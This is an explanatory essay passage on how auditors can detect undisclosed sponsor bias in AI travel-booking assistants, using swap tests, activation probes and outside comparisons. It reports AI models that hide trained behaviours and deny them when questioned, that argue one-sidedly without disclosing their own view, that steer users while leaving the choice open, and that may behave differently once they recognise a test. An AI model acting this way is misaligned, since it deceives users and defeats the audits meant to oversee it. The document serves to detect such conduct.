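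An auditor can also use the model's own choices to find ties. The auditor removes the sponsor and adjusts Flight B's fare until the model picks each flight half the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a more systematic version. It fits a value to each outcome from a model's choices between pairs, then tests the values on choices left out of the fit. Each of the 28 sets of values predicted more than 85% of those choices. The paper used the values to find outcomes that were far apart, but an auditor could use them to find close ones. High overall accuracy wouldn't confirm the ties, because pairs that are far apart are easy to predict. The auditor would also need to check that the model splits about evenly on the supposed ties.

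The larger problem is that an auditor using this method will mistake a trained bias for a preference. If training has made the model favour Flight B's airline by $40, the auditor will have to raise Flight B's fare by $40 to get an even split, and will then call that pair a tie. So the auditor should define *d* from the user's stated preferences and use the model's choices only to measure how erratic the model is.

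An audit could also use products other than flights. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) had Claude write five versions of each product, rising in price and quality, and paired each version with its neighbour to make 800 pairs. The researchers checked a tenth of the quality scores by hand. They also changed prices and quality slightly to measure how sensitive the choices were, and an auditor could estimate *b* in the same way. The versions in each pair are close in quality but aren't necessarily tied, because the better one also costs more.

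Models can miss a small difference between options even when no sponsor is involved. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, one of several otherwise identical products cost 1% less than the others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25%. Both are old models, and newer ones did better. But an auditor who saw only that an assistant had recommended a more expensive flight could easily mistake this kind of error for bias toward the sponsor.

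### Order, badges and brand names

Order bias is strongest in close calls, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that judge answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models had to choose between two summaries, and reversing the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the steadiest model and 53% for the least steady. Telling a shopping agent to ignore position barely reduced the bias in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. For each sponsor, the auditor should therefore put each flight first in half of the trials.

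An audit can check whether order affects a model's choice between two identical options, but this can miss order effects that appear only when the options differ. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the models called every pair of identical plain answers a tie in both orders, but order did affect their choices when only one answer had what looked like citations. A "partner fare" badge might have a similar effect, so the audit should include pairs in which only one flight has the badge.

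Brand preferences can hide a sponsor's influence. Suppose a model's preference for Flight A's airline makes *c* equal to 2. With *s* still at 0.8, the sponsored flight wins 59% of exact ties instead of 69%, and by the earlier formula the auditor needs about 260 trials instead of 52. The auditor can cancel the preference by making Flight B $100 cheaper.

The auditor can measure such a preference directly by swapping the names and leaving everything else unchanged. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) did this with ads matched to real search queries, after dropping queries that mentioned a company. It used 2,000 query-ad pairs for retail products and 878 for jobs.

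But a brand preference can itself come from the site's commercial interest. The site may have fine-tuned its model on revenue, which trained the model to favor the airlines that pay. Changing the sponsor in the prompt then has no effect, so *s* is zero and the commercial lean is part of *c*. To find it, the auditor has to compare the airlines' values of *c* before and after the fine-tuning. If the value for Flight B's airline rises by 0.8 relative to its rivals, and *b* is 0.02, the fine-tuning has given that airline a $40 advantage.

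When the adviser can ask questions, the auditor has to swap the sponsor before the first question. In Li's experiment, a model judged 20 conversations in which the adviser had asked only about the sponsored product's strength. It rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the customer had said, although five left the customer clearly worse off. A separate check on whether the adviser had asked about both products' strengths flagged all 20.

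### Errors in the measurement

The auditor still has to classify thousands of replies by which flight they recommend, usually with another model's help. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the flight-booking test from its published description, three mistakes at this stage each changed a result by tens of percentage points.

In one replication, the judging models were limited to 64 tokens per verdict. One used them all on private reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded each blank as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, compared with the around 65% expected from the original study. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens fixed this.

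Some of the tested models' answers arrived in the reasoning field. The software read only the usual field, which was empty, so it stored a blank reply that no judge saw. This lowered the count of replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. The software now checks both fields.

The remaining mistake was that the judge counted the word "sponsor" in the model's private reasoning as disclosure, which made a concealment rate of about 96% appear to be 3%. Maier and colleagues now remove the reasoning before judging.

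These three mistakes caused no crashes or obviously strange numbers. They also made the models look better than they were, so a site auditing itself would have had little reason to look for them. Reading a few dozen replies alongside their labels would probably have exposed all three.

An auditor can rely less on judges by having the assistant record its chosen flight number in a separate field. Judges agree fairly well about simple facts, such as whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight, but much less about whether it disclosed the sponsorship. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Maier and colleagues' judges scored at least 0.78 on the first question and between 0.14 and 0.56 on the second. The field doesn't capture the reply's wording, however, so an assistant could record Flight A while praising Flight B.

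Replies that name no winner need to be counted separately. If an assistant names the sponsored flight when it looks better and otherwise hands the choice back, it never recommends the unsponsored one. Dropping the undecided replies would put its sponsored share at 100%, while counting them as ties would make it look less biased. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* separates pairs that a model calls equal in both orders from pairs that it calls equal in only one. An assistant that hands back the choice only when Flight A is listed first is not really following the hand-back rule.

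Some replies are broken, so Liu ran six checks on the sales messages before interpreting them. One model had refused or hedged in 56% of its messages, and another had put internal identification codes in more than 80%. The measured effect also depended on whether repeated cases were merged, which left 143 pairs, or kept separate, which gave 409. An auditor should settle such choices before seeing the results, particularly if the site is paying for the audit.

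### Reading a position that the model does not state

An audit that only counts recommendations will miss an assistant that praises one flight but leaves the decision open. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues measured this kind of influence in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), though they didn't study commercial bias. They gave six models 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side six times per question to establish its own position. In fresh conversations, a user leaned one way or the other and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the tested model's own side.

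Each question gives two numbers:

own influence = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) / 2

user's influence = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when the user disagrees) / 2

Grok 4.6 opposed cancelling student debt whatever the user thought. In the published example it scored +4 both times, so its own influence was 4 and the user's was 0. A model that fully agreed with every user would score +4 and −4, so its own influence would be 0 and the user's would be 4.

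On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user, while Grok pushed its own view the most. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in almost nine out of ten replies, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude on 4%. Similarly, an assistant that hands close calls back to the user might have a strong preference for the sponsor or none. The auditor can find out by having the user reply "just pick one".

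When the models argued one-sidedly against the user's position, they didn't disclose that they had a position too in 85% of replies. Claude disclosed its view most often, in 42% of such replies.

Three of the models have downloadable weights, which let Pradhan and colleagues examine their internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to detect whether a request matched the model's own side. Ministral's answers on public policy followed the user almost perfectly, yet the probe identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. The researchers then altered the activity to push each model away from its own side. Ministral and Qwen reversed their advice, while Muse barely changed. The full-strength push garbled half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong left 96% fluent and moved the advice in the same direction.

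To detect a commercial lean, an auditor would replace the model's side with the sponsor's. Suppose positive scores now support Flight A, and a reply scores +1.5 when Flight A is sponsored and −0.5 when Flight B is. The average, 0.5, is a general preference for Flight A, like *c* in the swap test. Half the difference, 1.0, is the sponsor's influence, like *s*. The users would also need to start without a preference, as many travellers do, whereas Pradhan and colleagues always gave them one. They also used a single wording for each type of request.

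The probe would need a bigger change. Any model that reads a list of partner airlines will probably represent it internally, so a probe that identifies the sponsor shows only that the model has read the prompt. It would be more useful to train the probe on requests without sponsors to detect which flight the model rates as better for the user. If swapping the sponsor changes the probe's output when two flights are tied, the commission is distorting the comparison, much as it did for Hsee's human advisers. If the recommendation changes but the probe's output doesn't, the model is overriding its own comparison.

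A probe can clearly detect a signal that doesn't affect the answer. When Pradhan and colleagues asked the models to argue for an assigned side, the probe could still detect the models' own positions, but shifting the signal against those positions hardly changed the arguments. To test for an effect, an auditor would have to alter the signal and see whether the recommended flight changed. Reading and altering the signal both require the model's weights, which a travel site that rents a closed model doesn't have.

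### Who can carry out the audit

An outsider can pose as a traveller, much as researchers posed as savers in Boston, but can't change which airline is the sponsor and often doesn't know which one it is. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) presents a method for detecting undisclosed company policies from the outside. The auditor asks a target model and several models from other companies the same questions, then tests whether the target's answers stand out from the others'. One version measures how far each answer's meaning is from the others'. Another has a model grade the answers and compares the target's grade with the median of the rest. Neither version needs a correct answer to compare against, so both suit close calls.

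However, honest models can break the same tie differently, so an unusual answer isn't evidence of a commission. The method would also miss a lean that all the models share. The study included DeepSeek-R1 hosted by both DeepSeek and Amazon, which suggests a better test, comparing two deployments of the same model. An outsider who knew which model the travel site used could send that model the same flights through the API with a neutral prompt. A consistent difference from the site's answers would point to something the site had added.

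Outsiders can also compare recommendations before and after a commercial contract starts. If an assistant recommends an airline more often from the week a partnership begins, and the same model shows no change through the API, the partnership is the likely cause. The API comparison is essential because an ordinary model update can also change recommendations. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, an update moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top.

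Auditors can also test chatbot companies' own promises. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which implies that *s* is zero for every pair of options. Because free users can turn ads off, an outsider could ask ChatGPT about the same close calls from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers.

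A travel site can run the full swap test because it controls the system prompt and the commission data, but it also has the least reason to. Sites normally watch sales, and Liu points out that a rise in sales looks the same whether the assistant found better matches or steered people. The site also may not know about every commercial influence on its assistant. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured advertisements in the results that outside tools send back to models. An audit of only the system prompt would miss these advertisements.

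The model developer can test many sites at once and inspect any fine-tuning it hosts, though the sites are its customers. It can't rely on asking the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built with hidden behaviours that they did not admit to when asked directly. Auditors had more trouble with models trained on demonstrations than with those trained on written documents. Transcripts of successful bookings are demonstrations, so an assistant that a site trains on them may be harder to audit. In the same study, some auditing tools that worked well alone did not help an automated investigator.

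An embedded assessor works for an outside organisation but has access close to that of a company's own staff. An assessor at the travel site could run the swap test on the real system and read the training score without the site having to publish either. An assessor at the model developer would see the model but not the site's search software. The value of the arrangement depends on its terms, particularly whether the company can block a finding or decide which products the assessor may examine.

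Regulators could compare the site's contracts with its recommendations if they have the power to demand both. Liu reviews rules from the EU, the United States and China and finds that they prohibit manipulation or deception but don't specify how a company should measure either. A swap test could provide that measure. In a case like LendEDU's, a clear positive *s* would show that the site's claim to be unbiased was false.

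The results could also be published. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes dashboards that show how each shopping agent responds to price, position and sponsored tags. Publishing the strength of such influences in dollars would be a rough substitute for the criteria and weights that the airline booking systems had to disclose.

### Records, live traffic and recognisable tests

The tie-breaking procedure already saves the estimates and payments. An auditor also needs the exact model version, the system prompt, everything the tools returned and the full list of flights before the site filtered it. The version matters because companies change models without changing their names. Maier and colleagues suspect this happened with GPT-4o, which favoured sponsors much less often in their tests than in the original study. The full list matters because a swap test can't detect a better flight that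 the site removed beforehand.

Even complete records can't show what a user wanted. In an example from Li, an adviser asks whether comfort or battery life matters more in a pair of headphones. Two simulated customers both answer "comfort", and both get the same recommendation. It is right for one and wrong for the other, who cares most about a feature that the adviser never mentioned. An auditor can see that the question was one-sided, but can't tell which customer got the wrong recommendation, because the two transcripts are identical.

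The site can test live conversations by hiding all commission data from the assistant in a random 5% of them and comparing the results with the rest. On a site with a million requests and the spread of estimates assumed earlier (a standard deviation of $90), about 2,200 of the 50,000 blind conversations would fall inside a $5 band, compared with about 42,000 of the others. These samples are large enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points in the share of ties that go to the sponsor. The auditor should also compare how often each group produces a tie. If ties are more common when the assistant can see the commission, the commission is widening the band.

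A model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Invented airlines, round fares and lists of exactly two flights would make a test easy to spot. The site's software might also flag a customer who asks about hundreds of flights and never books one. Auditors can make their cases less obvious by copying real requests, with personal details removed, and by listing the usual number of flights. The live comparison avoids this problem because it uses real conversations. If it shows a lean that the swap test missed, the auditor should rerun the swap test on copies of those conversations to find out whether the model had recognised the test or the original cases were unrealistic.
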